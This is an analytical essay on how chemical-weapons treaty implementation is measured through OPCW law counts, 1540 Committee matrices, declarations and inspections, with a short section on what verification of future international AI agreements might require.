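# Laws adopted versus laws enforced: measuring treaty capacity-building, and what to measure for AI agreements

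## What treaty capacity-building is and what its measures are meant to show

Capacity-building, in arms control, is the help that treaty bodies, other governments and specialist charities give a state to carry out its treaty obligations. For example, a lawyer may help draft a statute, a trainer may teach customs officers to recognise a chemical, or a donor may pay for laboratory equipment. Weapons treaties need this help because much of what they forbid would happen inside private firms and at ordinary border posts, where national officials hold the powers of search and arrest and treaty bodies cannot prosecute offenders.

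The bodies that run these programmes mostly report how many states have passed a law or named a responsible office. There is much less evidence on whether an assisted state would catch a smuggler. Anyone drafting an international agreement on artificial intelligence that relied on every member to police its own data centres would face the same gap.

### What two regimes require of a state at home

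The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states and is administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The treaty binds governments, but individuals could also try to make chemical weapons. Article VII therefore requires each state to forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids the state itself, set criminal penalties, apply them to its nationals abroad, name a national authority, and report these steps to the OPCW. Article VI more broadly requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) serve only permitted purposes on its territory. This is harder than meeting the Article VII requirements because many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses.

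The Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, and the rules loosen from the first to the third. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist for legislators, sets out these rules. National law must confine Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses. It must bar trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with anyone in a state outside the Convention. Schedule 3 chemicals may go to such a state only after its government issues an end-user certificate.

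In 2013 the OPCW's members agreed on a minimum set of measures that the OPCW would look for in every state, even one with no chemical weapons and no plant to declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists these seven "initial measures": definitions of the key terms; controls on scheduled chemicals, with reporting of imports and exports; prohibitions; penalties; application to nationals abroad; a legal basis for detailed regulations; and a national authority. A state with a chemical industry needs more, including rules that require plants to declare what they make and let inspectors in. *National Implementation Measures*, by VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps states with such laws free of charge, divides the full set of rules into penal measures (what is a crime), control measures (who needs a licence, who must report) and enforcement measures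 (monitoring industry and punishing offenders). Nearly all of the seven initial measures fall under the first two headings.

The second regime, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (April 2004), is shorter and in one respect more demanding, because enforcement is part of the duty. Every state, whatever treaties it has joined, must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups and traffickers. States must also account for and secure the relevant materials, run border controls able to detect illicit trafficking, control exports, and punish violations. The Council created a committee to follow progress, but it has no inspectors and relies largely on what states report about themselves. The committee records each country's measures in a table called the 1540 matrix, and its *1540 Matrices*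 warns that these tables are not a tool for measuring compliance.

### The national authority, and why some states need help

A national authority is the government office that collects declarations, deals with the treaty body and receives its inspectors. A declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty body of its relevant facilities, activities or trade. As of July 2025, every member of the Convention except Somalia had a national authority. The authority may be a separate agency in a country with a large chemical industry, but in a country with little or none, according to the OPCW, it can be one or two people inside an existing ministry.

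The authority's paperwork can be heavy. An Indian legal text in the database Indian Kanoon describes continuous, time-bound data collection from industrial units across the country. The authority also depends on people outside it. Customs officers see the shipments, police and prosecutors handle the crimes, and several ministries are each responsible for some of the rules. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a planning guide for these offices, gives the authority the job of coordinating them.

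Many states struggle with this. In 2004 the Security Council foresaw that some would lack legal and regulatory infrastructure, experience or resources. States have since told the OPCW that they have too few staff, high turnover, little technical expertise and poor record-keeping. Some do not have complete information about their own laws on chemical weapons, partly because other ministries change the rules without telling the national authority. Some draft laws have remained unpassed for years.

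The help partly addresses these complaints. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW reviewed draft and existing laws on request, held two sessions of a forum at which states looked for gaps in their legislation, and helped ten states discuss five new mentoring partnerships. It also brought in four decision-makers from one country to hear why their draft bill mattered. Most of this work aimed to get laws written and passed, though the OPCW also ran a workshop on applying chemical security law. Its training courses, which have reached thousands of people since 1997, have gradually moved from drafting towards laboratory analysis and customs work.

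### International inspectors and a state's own policing

Two kinds of checking take place under the Convention. OPCW inspectors visit declared industrial plants and compare what they find with what the state declared. National officials police the state's own firms, including those that have declared nothing and that international inspectors have no reason to visit. A successful OPCW inspection shows that a known plant matched its declaration and that the state let the inspectors in, but it provides very little evidence about whether the state could find a trader it didn't already know about.

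The public record is far better on the international side, and the OPCW's 2019 planning guide helps explain why. The guide divides a state's tasks into obligations and "best practices". States are obliged to submit declarations, receive OPCW inspections and enforce the controls on trade in scheduled chemicals. But the guide lists most of the work of enforcing those controls under best practices, including looking for discrepancies in firms' reports, monitoring trade flows, training customs officers and organising national inspections. Even the national inspections have a mild purpose in the guide: officials are to share expertise, help with declarations, make sure security is adequate and prepare the site for a possible OPCW visit.

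States also don't have to report the results. Article VII requires a state to inform the OPCW of the legislative and administrative measures it has taken, but sharing information with other members about chemical weapons cases and prosecutions is only a best practice. A state can therefore meet its reporting duty without revealing whether it has ever investigated a company.

The OPCW adds that its lists are a reference guide with no legal force, and a state that never checked anything would have trouble arguing that it had met Article VI. Still, the division shows which activities leave a record at the OPCW in The Hague.

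### From assistance to enforcement: one invented importer

Tamarind Inks is a hypothetical firm in a small coastal state that has no chemical plants to declare. It imports thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists thiodiglycol on Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. At first the state has no law covering such chemicals, so Tamarind doesn't have to report its imports, and the customs officer at the port treats the drums as ordinary solvent.

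First, lawyers from the OPCW or VERTIC help to prepare a bill, and a few officials attend a course. Once parliament passes the bill, Tamarind must report its imports and may not sell thiodiglycol to a buyer in a state outside the Convention. The country then joins the 130 that have laws covering all the initial measures, even if nothing has changed at the port. The OPCW's checklist leaves details such as quantity thresholds and the treatment of weak mixtures to later regulations, and until someone writes those, Tamarind may not know which of its shipments the law covers.

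Next the state needs a staffed office. Two officials in the trade ministry become the national authority, receive Tamarind's figures and send the annual declaration to The Hague. If one of them moves to another post and nobody takes over the files, the authority still exists on paper.

Officials then have to check the reports. Suppose Tamarind bought 25 tonnes last year, reported 10, and secretly sold the other 15 to a buyer in a country outside the Convention. The officials could discover this by comparing Tamarind's report with customs entries. If they miss it, the exporting state will still have declared 25 tonnes, which creates a transfer discrepancy, a mismatch between what the exporting and importing states declare about the same trade. The OPCW can ask the two governments to explain it. The mismatch does not prove a crime, because the drums may have left one port in December and reached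 the other in January, or a clerk may have used the wrong customs code. To find out, someone still has to count the drums at Tamarind's warehouse.

The last step is for officials to act on their finding that 15 tonnes are missing. They can refer the case to a prosecutor, suspend Tamarind's licence, or accept a corrected form and close the file. Only the first two would give other importers much reason to report honestly.

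Each link is necessary, but none guarantees the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the office has staff four years out of five, the staff compare a third of import reports with customs data, a comparison always exposes a false report, and half of the exposed cases end in a penalty. The state would have a perfect score on the count of laws, but Tamarind's illegal sale would have about a 13% chance of being punished (0.8 × 0.33 × 0.5), leaving aside the second chance to catch it that the exporter's declaration provides.

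### The terms used to judge results

Evaluators call the things a programme can deliver itself, such as a law or a trained official, its outputs. The outcome is the change in practice that follows, which depends on what other people do. In Tamarind's country, the new statute is an output, and the outcome is that customs officers now stop undeclared drums. In its 2019 guide, the OPCW asks states to plan for both, and labels outputs short-term and outcomes long-term. Those labels don't always fit, since a law may take ten years to pass and a trained officer may stop a shipment the following week.

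The guide encourages states to devise their own indicators, but its action plan template has a status column with only two options, "completed" and "in progress". A state could fill in this column for every action without learning whether anything had changed at the port.

Assessors of money-laundering controls judge technical compliance, meaning whether the required rules exist, separately from effectiveness, meaning whether those rules work. Resolution 1540 covers both, because it requires states to adopt laws and to enforce them. The OPCW's guide also includes a step for reviewing effectiveness, but two of its four suggested questions are about the rules: whether they meet the Convention's baseline, and whether customs authorities have sufficient legal powers. The other two are about whether controls are adequate against new threats and what incentives industry has to report. A state could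 answer all four without knowing how many violations its officers had found.

Violation counts are also hard to interpret. If Tamarind's country reports no cases in ten years, its traders may be honest or its officials may not be looking. Telling these apart requires the detection rate, the share of actual violations that the authority finds. Nobody knows how many actual violations there are, so examiners usually run a seeded test, in which they plant a known discrepancy, such as a false import figure filed by a cooperating firm, and record whether the authority finds it.

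### What an AI agreement might ask, and whether one exists

The proposed international limits on AI would give states a similar job with different goods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training. They treat verification as key because the parties do not trust each other. A state would probably have to know where the large data centres on its territory are, who holds the specialised chips and how many, and whether anyone is using them to train above the limit. The counterpart to Tamarind would be a firm that imports 25,000 chips and reports 10,000.

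Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying the most advanced AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, describe verification methods that "vary in maturity" and still need more research and testing.

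As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires states to verify any of this. The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limits on chips or training runs. It is not in force. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, made in May by the European Union, which is not a Council of Europe member.

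The presidents of the United States and China met in Washington in September 2026 but reached no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The two governments did agree to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next round of talks due by November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

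## Official counts of laws and designated authorities

Tamarind's country joined a list of 130 states when it passed its bill. The list comes from a yearly questionnaire. In March 2025 the OPCW asked all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to fill in two tables, one for the seven initial measures and one for the extra rules that a state with a declarable chemical industry needs. OPCW staff compared the answers with earlier ones and asked about inconsistencies. They then sorted the members into three groups: states whose legislation covers all the initial measures, states whose legislation covers some, and states with none. The count closed on 31 July 2025.

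### Where the answers come from

The counts rely on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 governments replied, the second-highest number since the seven measures were introduced, compared with only 53 in both 2014 and 2015. When a government doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its status unchanged. In 2025 this applied to most of the 57 states that didn't reply (two of them, Luxembourg and São Tomé and Príncipe, provided updates through consultations instead). A decade earlier it applied to more than two thirds of member states.

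Some of the carried-over answers are old. An annex to the OPCW's count gives the year of each country's last update. For 103 of the 130 states with a full set of laws, that year is 2025, but for twelve it is 2020 or earlier. Kiribati and Niue were last updated in 2010, the Comoros in 2011 and Lesotho in 2012, so their "complete" ratings rest on information older than the 2013 criteria. Parliaments seldom repeal such laws, though, so a statute that Kiribati had in 2010 is probably still in force. The dates also aren't perfectly reliable. The annex gives 2015 for the Cook Islands, although the same document lists it among the states that sent updates in the latest round.

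A country with a usable statute could also be wrongly counted as having none because it hasn't told the OPCW about it. The group with no legislation includes both states that told the OPCW they had no law and states that told it nothing. Only nine of the 27 countries in this group answered in 2025, and another nine have never made a submission about their laws.

The OPCW holds the text of at least some of the relevant laws for 159 states, so at least seven of the 166 states with some legislation have never sent a text. During the year, it reviewed draft or existing laws from six states, provision by provision. It also has an online form, in use since 2020, that shows a state's new answers beside its old ones. About 40% of the 2025 replies used this form. The comparison makes a sudden change easy to spot, but it would not reveal a wrong answer that a ministry repeats every year.

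In 2025 some states reported a less complete set of laws than they had reported before. The OPCW asked them why, and some then amended their answers. The OPCW attributes the confusion partly to poor record-keeping, which is plausible given how often officials change jobs. If a government can be unsure from one year to the next whether it has a law, its answer is weak evidence that its customs officers are applying that law.

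The OPCW also uses judgement when it sorts countries into groups. Some countries put their chemical weapons offences in a general penal code, where a list of chemical definitions would look out of place, and others have a clause that imports the definitions of any treaty they have joined. The OPCW asks these states how treaty terms work in their courts, then makes what it calls a "reasonable determination". This seems a sensible way to compare very different legal systems, although two careful lawyers might sometimes put the same country in different groups.

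### What the 130 is made of

In 2013 the OPCW counted 107 states with all the initial measures, 35 with some and 47 with no legislation. By 2025 the figures were 130, 36 and 27. Four states joined the Convention in between (Syria, Myanmar, Angola and the State of Palestine), and none of them has all the measures yet. The number of states with all the measures has grown by about two a year. At that pace the remaining 63 would need about another 33 years, but there is no strong reason to expect the pace to hold, since these states are presumably the harder cases.

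The total most recently rose from 128 to 130, when the OPCW recorded the Philippines and Samoa as complete after reviewing their newest submissions and what it knew of their legal frameworks. The Philippines was among eleven states that submitted additional legal texts or other updates on their measures that year. The OPCW says better communication with the Pacific islands helped it learn that Samoa's status had changed. Its accounts do not give the date of a new law in either country. The total can rise because a parliament has passed a law, but it can also rise without any change for importers, because a ministry has reported an old statute or OPCW lawyers have read a text more closely.

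The OPCW also counts most of the measures one by one, and these figures are more useful than the total.

| Provision fully in national law | States in 2013 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of chemical weapons | 123 | 148 |
| Definition of toxic chemicals | 94 | 143 |
| Definition of precursors | 95 | 141 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 1 chemicals | 103 | 136 |
| Reporting of trade in Schedule 2 chemicals | 98 | 133 |
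| Reporting of trade in Schedule 3 chemicals | 98 | 134 |
| Application to nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Legal basis for detailed regulations | 95 | 142 |
| All initial measures | 107 | 130 |

The 2013 column is inconsistent. A state has all the measures only if it has each of them, so the last row can't be larger than the smallest number above it. Yet in 2013 the OPCW listed 107 states as complete when only 95 had a recorded legal basis for regulations and only 94 had a full definition of toxic chemicals. Either the 2013 total was too high or the records of individual measures were incomplete. The 2025 column doesn't have this problem, but the growth since 2013 is uncertain and may be larger than the totals suggest. If the true 2013 figure was 94 or lower, at least 36 states have completed their laws since then, rather than 23.

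The OPCW's figures on measures for the chemical industry are also odd. It reports that 126 states have adopted at least one of the additional measures for declarable plants, but that 159 have fully adopted one of those measures, the rules for a state's initial declaration of its plants. These can't be counts of the same thing, since all 159 states would belong in the first count. The larger figure may include states that filed an initial declaration, whether or not they had a law behind it, but the OPCW doesn't explain the difference. The 126 figure is also loose. It includes states with only one of the additional measures as well as states with all of them, and it includes states that adopted measures despite having no declarable plants. Some states that do have such plants have yet to report any of these measures.

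For enforcement, it is more informative to compare the total with the number of states that have the necessary criminal law. In 2025, 153 states had fully banned what the Convention forbids, and 150 had penalties to match. So at least 20 states could prosecute someone for making a chemical weapon even though they are not among the 130. They often lack a more routine provision. The two provisions with the fewest adopters are the application of the law to nationals abroad and the reporting of trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. The reporting rule determines whether a firm like Tamarind has to tell anybody about its thiodiglycol. A further eleven states have that rule in part.

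Because the rating is all or nothing, it can group countries in surprising ways. Yemen, after a decade of civil war, is in the top group with the Central African Republic and Sudan, while Iceland is in the middle group with San Marino and Andorra. The rating is correct by its own criteria, since Yemen has reported a full set of provisions to the OPCW and Iceland has not, but it would be a poor predictor of where a smuggler would be caught.

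The count of national authorities is even less informative. It includes 192 of 193 states, so it can no longer distinguish working authorities from those that exist in name only. The OPCW evidently knows more about which ones work well, because its mentoring programme pairs weaker authorities with ones that "have proven to be effective". In the latest year, it arranged exchange visits between India and Kenya, Malaysia and Sri Lanka, and the United States and Guatemala. The grounds for choosing the mentors would be worth publishing, although the OPCW depends on its members' goodwill and might understandably not want to rank them.

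None of these figures measures whether states use their laws. The OPCW describes several requirements as abilities. For example, legislation should ensure that a state is "in a position to" supply trade data or to guarantee inspectors access to a plant. But the evidence the OPCW collects for these requirements is the legislation itself. The declarations that states send in are recorded separately, in the OPCW's operating records.

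### Whether the laws are up to date

The official figures do measure more than adoption in one case. In November 2019 the Convention's members changed Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, to add Novichok-type nerve agents, which attackers had used in Salisbury, England, the year before. The changes took effect for every member on 7 June 2020. A state with an attentive authority would then have needed to review its own law and, in many cases, amend it.

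How much work this took depended on how the law had been written. The OPCW found at least four approaches. Some countries attach the schedules to the statute, some put them in regulations, some include them in a wider national list of controlled goods, and some only refer to the schedules in the Convention. A statute that only refers to the Convention may need no change, but changing a list attached to a statute probably requires going back to parliament.

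By July 2025, more than five years after the changes took effect, the OPCW knew of 82 states where they applied in national law, either through an amendment or automatically. Another 12 had begun the process. The other 99 had either not acted or not reported doing so.

| Region | Members | All initial measures | 2019 changes known to be in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 13 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 19 |
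| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 17 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 21 |
| All members | 193 | 130 | 82 |

Even if all 82 belong to the top group, at least 48 of the 130 "complete" states are not known to have a current list. The gap is clearest in Eastern Europe, where all 23 states have the full set of initial measures but the OPCW can confirm the new chemicals for only 12. Four more are working on adding them. In Latin America the two columns nearly match, perhaps because more countries there let treaty amendments take effect directly, though that is a guess.

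The low figure of 82 is a minimum. The OPCW's online form has had a section for this question only since 2024, and just 22 states gave an update on it in the latest year, so some governments have surely made the change without reporting it. An out-of-date list also does limited harm to the criminal law. The Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, and a national law that copies the ban would still apply to a person who made a Novichok agent to kill someone. But the country loses earlier warning, because a laboratory that made a small amount of the new agent for research might need no licence, and nobody would have to report its transfer.

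This is a better measure than the headline count, though. It has a start date, it requires someone in the country to notice a change and respond, and it can go down relative to what the treaty demands. The count of initial measures almost never falls, since a law stays on the books whether or not anyone maintains it. If the members amend the schedules again, the number of months each state takes to respond would give some indication of whether its national authority is active, but not whether the authority could find an unreported shipment.

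### The 1540 matrix

The Security Council's 1540 Committee keeps its own record, a matrix for each UN member. A small group of the Committee's experts, rather than the state itself, prepares each matrix. They work mostly from the reports that states have sent in and add other official information, including what governments have told other international organisations. The Committee sends the draft to the state for comment. Once the Committee and the state agree on the contents, it approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it.

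One advantage of this approach over the OPCW's questionnaire is that someone outside the government reads the law and decides whether it counts. But the government has to agree to the result before anyone else sees it. That is reasonable for a committee that wants states to keep talking to it, but it would work poorly for an assessor who might have to report unfavorable findings.

Each matrix divides the resolution's requirements into fields, and in certain fields the experts enter one of four codes.

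| Entry | What it means |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or the state has cited a law or official practice as evidence of them |
| ? | The measures cited may be incomplete or not directly relevant |
| NA | The field doesn't apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
| Blank | There is too little information to enter an X or a question mark |

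None of these codes means "no". A field may be blank because the country has no such law or because its last report didn't cover the subject, and a reader can't tell which. The OPCW's no-legislation group mixes the same two situations. An X means that the experts found evidence of a relevant measure. The 1540 Committee says twice that it does not mean the state has fully met its obligation.

The rule for entering an X is the same in the fields that deal with enforcement. A reference to "the applicable legal basis or executive behaviour" is sufficient, and the legal basis for enforcement is the clause that sets the penalty. When the law in Tamarind's country passes, the experts can enter an X for the ban on supplying chemical weapons to terrorists and another for the penalty, citing the article that provides for, say, ten years in prison. The X for the penalty stays the same whether the country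 convicts a trader three years later or never investigates anybody. It shows that a penalty is on the books, but not whether courts have ever imposed it.

The phrase "executive behaviour" means a government could cite the work of its licensing office or a series of seizures, and the experts could accept that as evidence. Some of the Xs may well rest on practice, then, but a total combines these with the Xs that rest on laws. To separate them, someone would have to follow up the references in each country's table.

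The tables are also hard to compare over time. The Committee approved new templates in 2013 and 2017, both intended to reduce the number of fields. Tables from before 2013 and after 2017 therefore cover different sets of questions, so a change in a country's number of Xs might reflect the new templates rather than a change in the country.

The Committee's broader claims about progress are hard to weigh for the same reasons. In November 2022 its chair, Juan Ramón de la Fuente Ramírez of Mexico, told the Security Council that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained a long-term task, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. The Committee was then finishing a comprehensive review and had consulted states, international organisations, charities and academics. Its main record of national measures is the matrix, so "progress" here probably means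 mostly that more states have shown the Committee more laws. That may be real progress, but it could happen even if smuggling had become easier.

The chair also reported on voluntary action plans, in which a state sets out what it intends to do about its regulations and controls and where it needs help. According to the chair's United Nations statement, 38 states had submitted 46 such plans since 2007. The plans record intentions, so counting them is a step further from measuring enforcement than counting laws. They are useful because the Committee tries to match states that ask for help with governments and organisations that offer it, and a plan makes the request more specific.

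These records will continue for some time. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported that, a week after that briefing, the Council extended the Committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032.

### The case for counting laws

It would be unfair to leave the counts there, because the people who keep them have good reasons for doing so.

The most basic reason is that courts can't convict anyone under a law that doesn't exist. If Tamarind's country had no statute, its officials could find proof of the secret sale of 15 tonnes and still have nothing to charge the firm with. At a conference for 23 African states in April 2025, the OPCW used role-playing exercises to show why prosecutors need such a law and to help delegates answer colleagues at home who think it unnecessary. By the OPCW's count, 43 members have yet to report a full set of penalties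 for breaking the Convention's main ban. Prosecutors in those countries might have to rely on ordinary laws about murder, poison or explosives.

This argument is sound, and it makes a missing law strong evidence that a state can't enforce the treaty, though a complete set is only weak evidence that it can. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 58 of the 193 members could catch a sale like Tamarind's, and that none of them could do it without the full set of laws. Before checking the list, we would give any member a 30% chance of being able to catch the sale. That chance falls to zero for a state outside the 130 with the full set, but rises only to 45% (58 out of 130) for a state inside. In practice, a missing law is weaker evidence than in this example, since a state may lack only the clause on nationals abroad and still police its own port perfectly well. The count of 150 states with penalties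 therefore supports the argument from prosecution better than the count of 130 with the full set.

A second defence is that counting shows where help is needed. The members asked for the current criteria in 2013 partly because the old ones, which were out of date, didn't help to plan assistance. The OPCW says the new criteria allowed it to stop offering every country the same assistance. There is some evidence for this. In 2024 it identified four countries that had not even drafted a law, and by the following year three of them had sent updated information. The year's two forums on gaps in legislation were for Namibia and São Tomé and Príncipe, and the decision-makers it invited to The Hague included three members of parliament from the Marshall Islands, which had a bill close to adoption.

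Of the 63 states without a full set of laws, 59 already have a draft. Andorra, Eritrea, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda have none on record. Some of the drafts are very old. Equatorial Guinea's is listed as "under development and consideration" in an entry last updated in 2007. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have abandoned earlier drafts and are starting again. Besides staff turnover, the OPCW blames the delays on governments with more pressing business, elections that bring in new ministers who have to hear the case for the laws from the beginning, and ministries that don't coordinate. It lists a lack of drafting expertise last and says it affects "a few countries".

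So the counts do expose gaps, but drafting help can fill fewer of them than defenders of the counts assume. Most of these countries need somebody at home who will push a bill through parliament. The OPCW seems to have understood this, since its programmes for members of parliament and its role-playing exercises aim more to persuade than to help with drafting. It is hard to tell from the totals whether these efforts work, because the totals change by two or three countries a year for many reasons.

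Using one count both to choose which states get help and to report their progress is also risky. Once a state reaches the top group, the count shows no further gap, though its inspectors may have no vehicle and its customs officers may never have seen a list of chemicals. The OPCW doesn't follow the count strictly. Sri Lanka has a full set of laws and still received a mentor, and the mentoring covers inspections and trade controls as well as legislation. But to justify giving "complete" states this kind of help, the OPCW needs other information that the annual figures don't include.

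The last defence of the matrices is that the 1540 Committee itself warns that they don't measure compliance. They exist to help the Committee talk to states and arrange assistance. The Committee's *Nouveau projet (2017) de tableaux établis par le Comité 1540* (2017), a draft of the template in French, has the same warning at the top of the form, so the warning isn't a recent excuse. Critics who complain that the matrices don't measure enforcement are objecting to a claim the Committee never made.

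That answers the charge that the Committee misleads people, but it still leaves enforcement unmeasured. The Committee monitors how states carry out a resolution that demands enforcement, so it is fair to ask where the evidence of enforcement is, if not in the matrix. People outside the Committee also use the tables as data, despite the warning. Gibson and Shirazyan's *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* draws on matrices and national reports to find out how many states apply their weapons laws to acts committed abroad, and how far those laws reach. The matrix is a suitable source for that question because the answer is in the text of a law. But counting the Xs in every published table would not show how many states have ever punished a trafficker.

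The OPCW has a weaker claim to the same defence. In 2013 its members asked for "a comprehensive and objective analysis" of national implementation that would track progress, and the OPCW presents its yearly totals as an answer to that request. It describes the result as steady progress in the "status of implementation", although it has counted only the states that report having adopted certain provisions. A more modest name for the figure would prevent a good deal of misunderstanding.

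## Operating records: declarations, inspections, trade data and prosecutions

Carrying out a law produces records, and some of those on chemical weapons are public. By 31 March each year, states with relevant activities must send the OPCW a declaration of what they did with scheduled chemicals in the previous year, including imports and exports, and update their lists of chemical plants. The national authority has to collect figures from firms and add them up, so a declaration is at least modest evidence of a functioning office.

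### Who files a declaration

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 of the 193 members as having filed declarations for 2024, 76 of them by the deadline. The year before, 76 of 102 filed on time, according to the OPCW's annual report on the Convention (2025). For 2025, 72 states met the deadline.

Punctuality is a crude measure. Belgium missed the deadline for 2024 by one day and Kuwait by 364, and both count as late. Uzbekistan counts as on time, but its declaration for 2024 is dated 5 December 2024, almost four weeks before the year ended. Either someone mistyped the date or officials reported the year's activities early.

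It is more useful to ask whether the states that have laws are also the ones that file declarations. The OPCW publishes one list of states that file and another that sorts members by the laws they have reported, so anyone can compare the two country by country.

| Laws reported by July 2025 | All members | Filed for 2024 | African members | Filed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All initial measures | 130 | 86 | 25 | 8 |
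| Some initial measures | 36 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| No legislation | 27 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Total | 193 | 101 | 52 | 13 |

Across all members, about two thirds of the states with a full set of laws filed declarations, compared with 7% of those with none. Much of this gap probably reflects wealth and industry. Germany, for example, has a large chemical sector, so it has a lot to declare, and it also has many lawyers who can write the laws.

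Looking only at Africa removes some of that difference, and the link becomes much weaker. Of the 25 African states with complete laws, eight filed: Algeria, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mauritius, Morocco, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia. A quarter of all African members filed, so we would expect about six of the 25 to have filed if laws had nothing to do with filing. A difference of two countries could easily be chance.

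Kenya and Libya filed on time even though the OPCW records them as having no legislation. Kenya filed on 28 March 2025, three days early, and was on time again the next year. Its declaration included national figures on Schedule 3 chemicals and an update on its chemical plants, so Kenyan officials were evidently getting information, perhaps from customs or under a more general law. Libya filed on the last permitted day. By contrast, 17 African states with a complete set of laws filed nothing for 2024.

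Many of those 17 may have had nothing to file, since a country that makes no scheduled chemicals and imports only small amounts can legitimately be absent from the list. Some states in this position send a "nil declaration", a form stating that they had no declarable activities, though officials may sign one without checking. Only eleven states sent one for 2024, including Burkina Faso and Sudan. For most of the 92 members missing from the list, an outsider can't tell whether officials checked and found nothing or whether nobody checked.

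The OPCW can tell more easily, because exporting states report where their chemicals go. For 2023, 102 states submitted declarations, which showed 124 states trading in Schedule 3 chemicals. So at least 22 countries seem to be on record only because a trading partner reported them. They may have traded less than the amount that must be declared. But the OPCW could count the states that declared nothing even though their partners declared exports to them above that amount. This count would be a far better indicator of dormant authorities than the number of states that have named an authority.

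Declarations can also show small changes that the count of laws misses. Namibia, one of the two countries that had a forum on gaps in their legislation, is not on the list for 2024, but it sent a nil declaration for 2025 on time. One form is very weak evidence that the help worked, but at least an official had to act to produce it.

### What inspectors find at declared plants

Once a state has declared its plants, the OPCW can inspect them. At the end of 2024, 5,072 facilities in 80 countries were open to routine inspection, and the OPCW made 200 inspections during the year. The inspection rate varies widely by type of site. Most of the plants make organic chemicals that are on none of the three schedules, and are listed below as "other chemical plants".

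| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap between visits at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The OPCW made 241 such inspections a year until 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and has not fully recovered. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supports going back to 241. That would raise the share of sites visited in a year from about 4% to about 5%.

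In 2024, inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the label for compliance questions that an inspection leaves open, but in 108 of the 200 inspections they recommended that the state add information to its declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention.

So more than half of the inspections found something missing from the paperwork. The OPCW doesn't say how serious the gaps were, and many may have been trivial, such as an incomplete description of a plant's products. Still, national authorities collect this information, so the figure of 108 is better evidence of the quality of their work than the count of laws is. It would be much more useful if it were broken down by country, or at least split between states that had received help and states that hadn't. Commercial secrecy and governments' pride probably both prevent such a breakdown.

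The OPCW also mentions three inspections at plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection, because of errors in declarations. (Its wording, "in addition", leaves it unclear whether these three were among the 200.) In all three cases, a plant was wrongly listed as open to inspection. Routine inspections can reveal that kind of error, but their results will not show when an authority has wrongly left a plant off its list, because inspectors never go there.

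The Convention allows a member to request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW inspects a place in another member's territory, including an undeclared site. No state requested one in 2024. Routine inspections rely mainly on records and observation; inspectors took and analysed samples in only six of them.

The biggest limitation of the OPCW's industry inspection figures for assessing assistance is that 113 members have no inspectable plants. Tamarind's country is one of them, so the figures would be the same whether its officials did excellent work or none at all.

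### Syria's declaration

Syria is the clearest case of a state that had a national authority and made false declarations. It joined the Convention in September 2013, three weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and declared a weapons programme. The OPCW then confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities and of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014. A comparison of the declared list with what inspectors verified would have shown a very good match.

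Syria's original chemical weapons declaration was wrong, and Syria amended it 20 times under questioning by the OPCW. The amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues about the declaration and resolved seven. Its inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah in November 2018. They were still asking about it six years later, during their eleventh round of inspections there, and received no new technical information.

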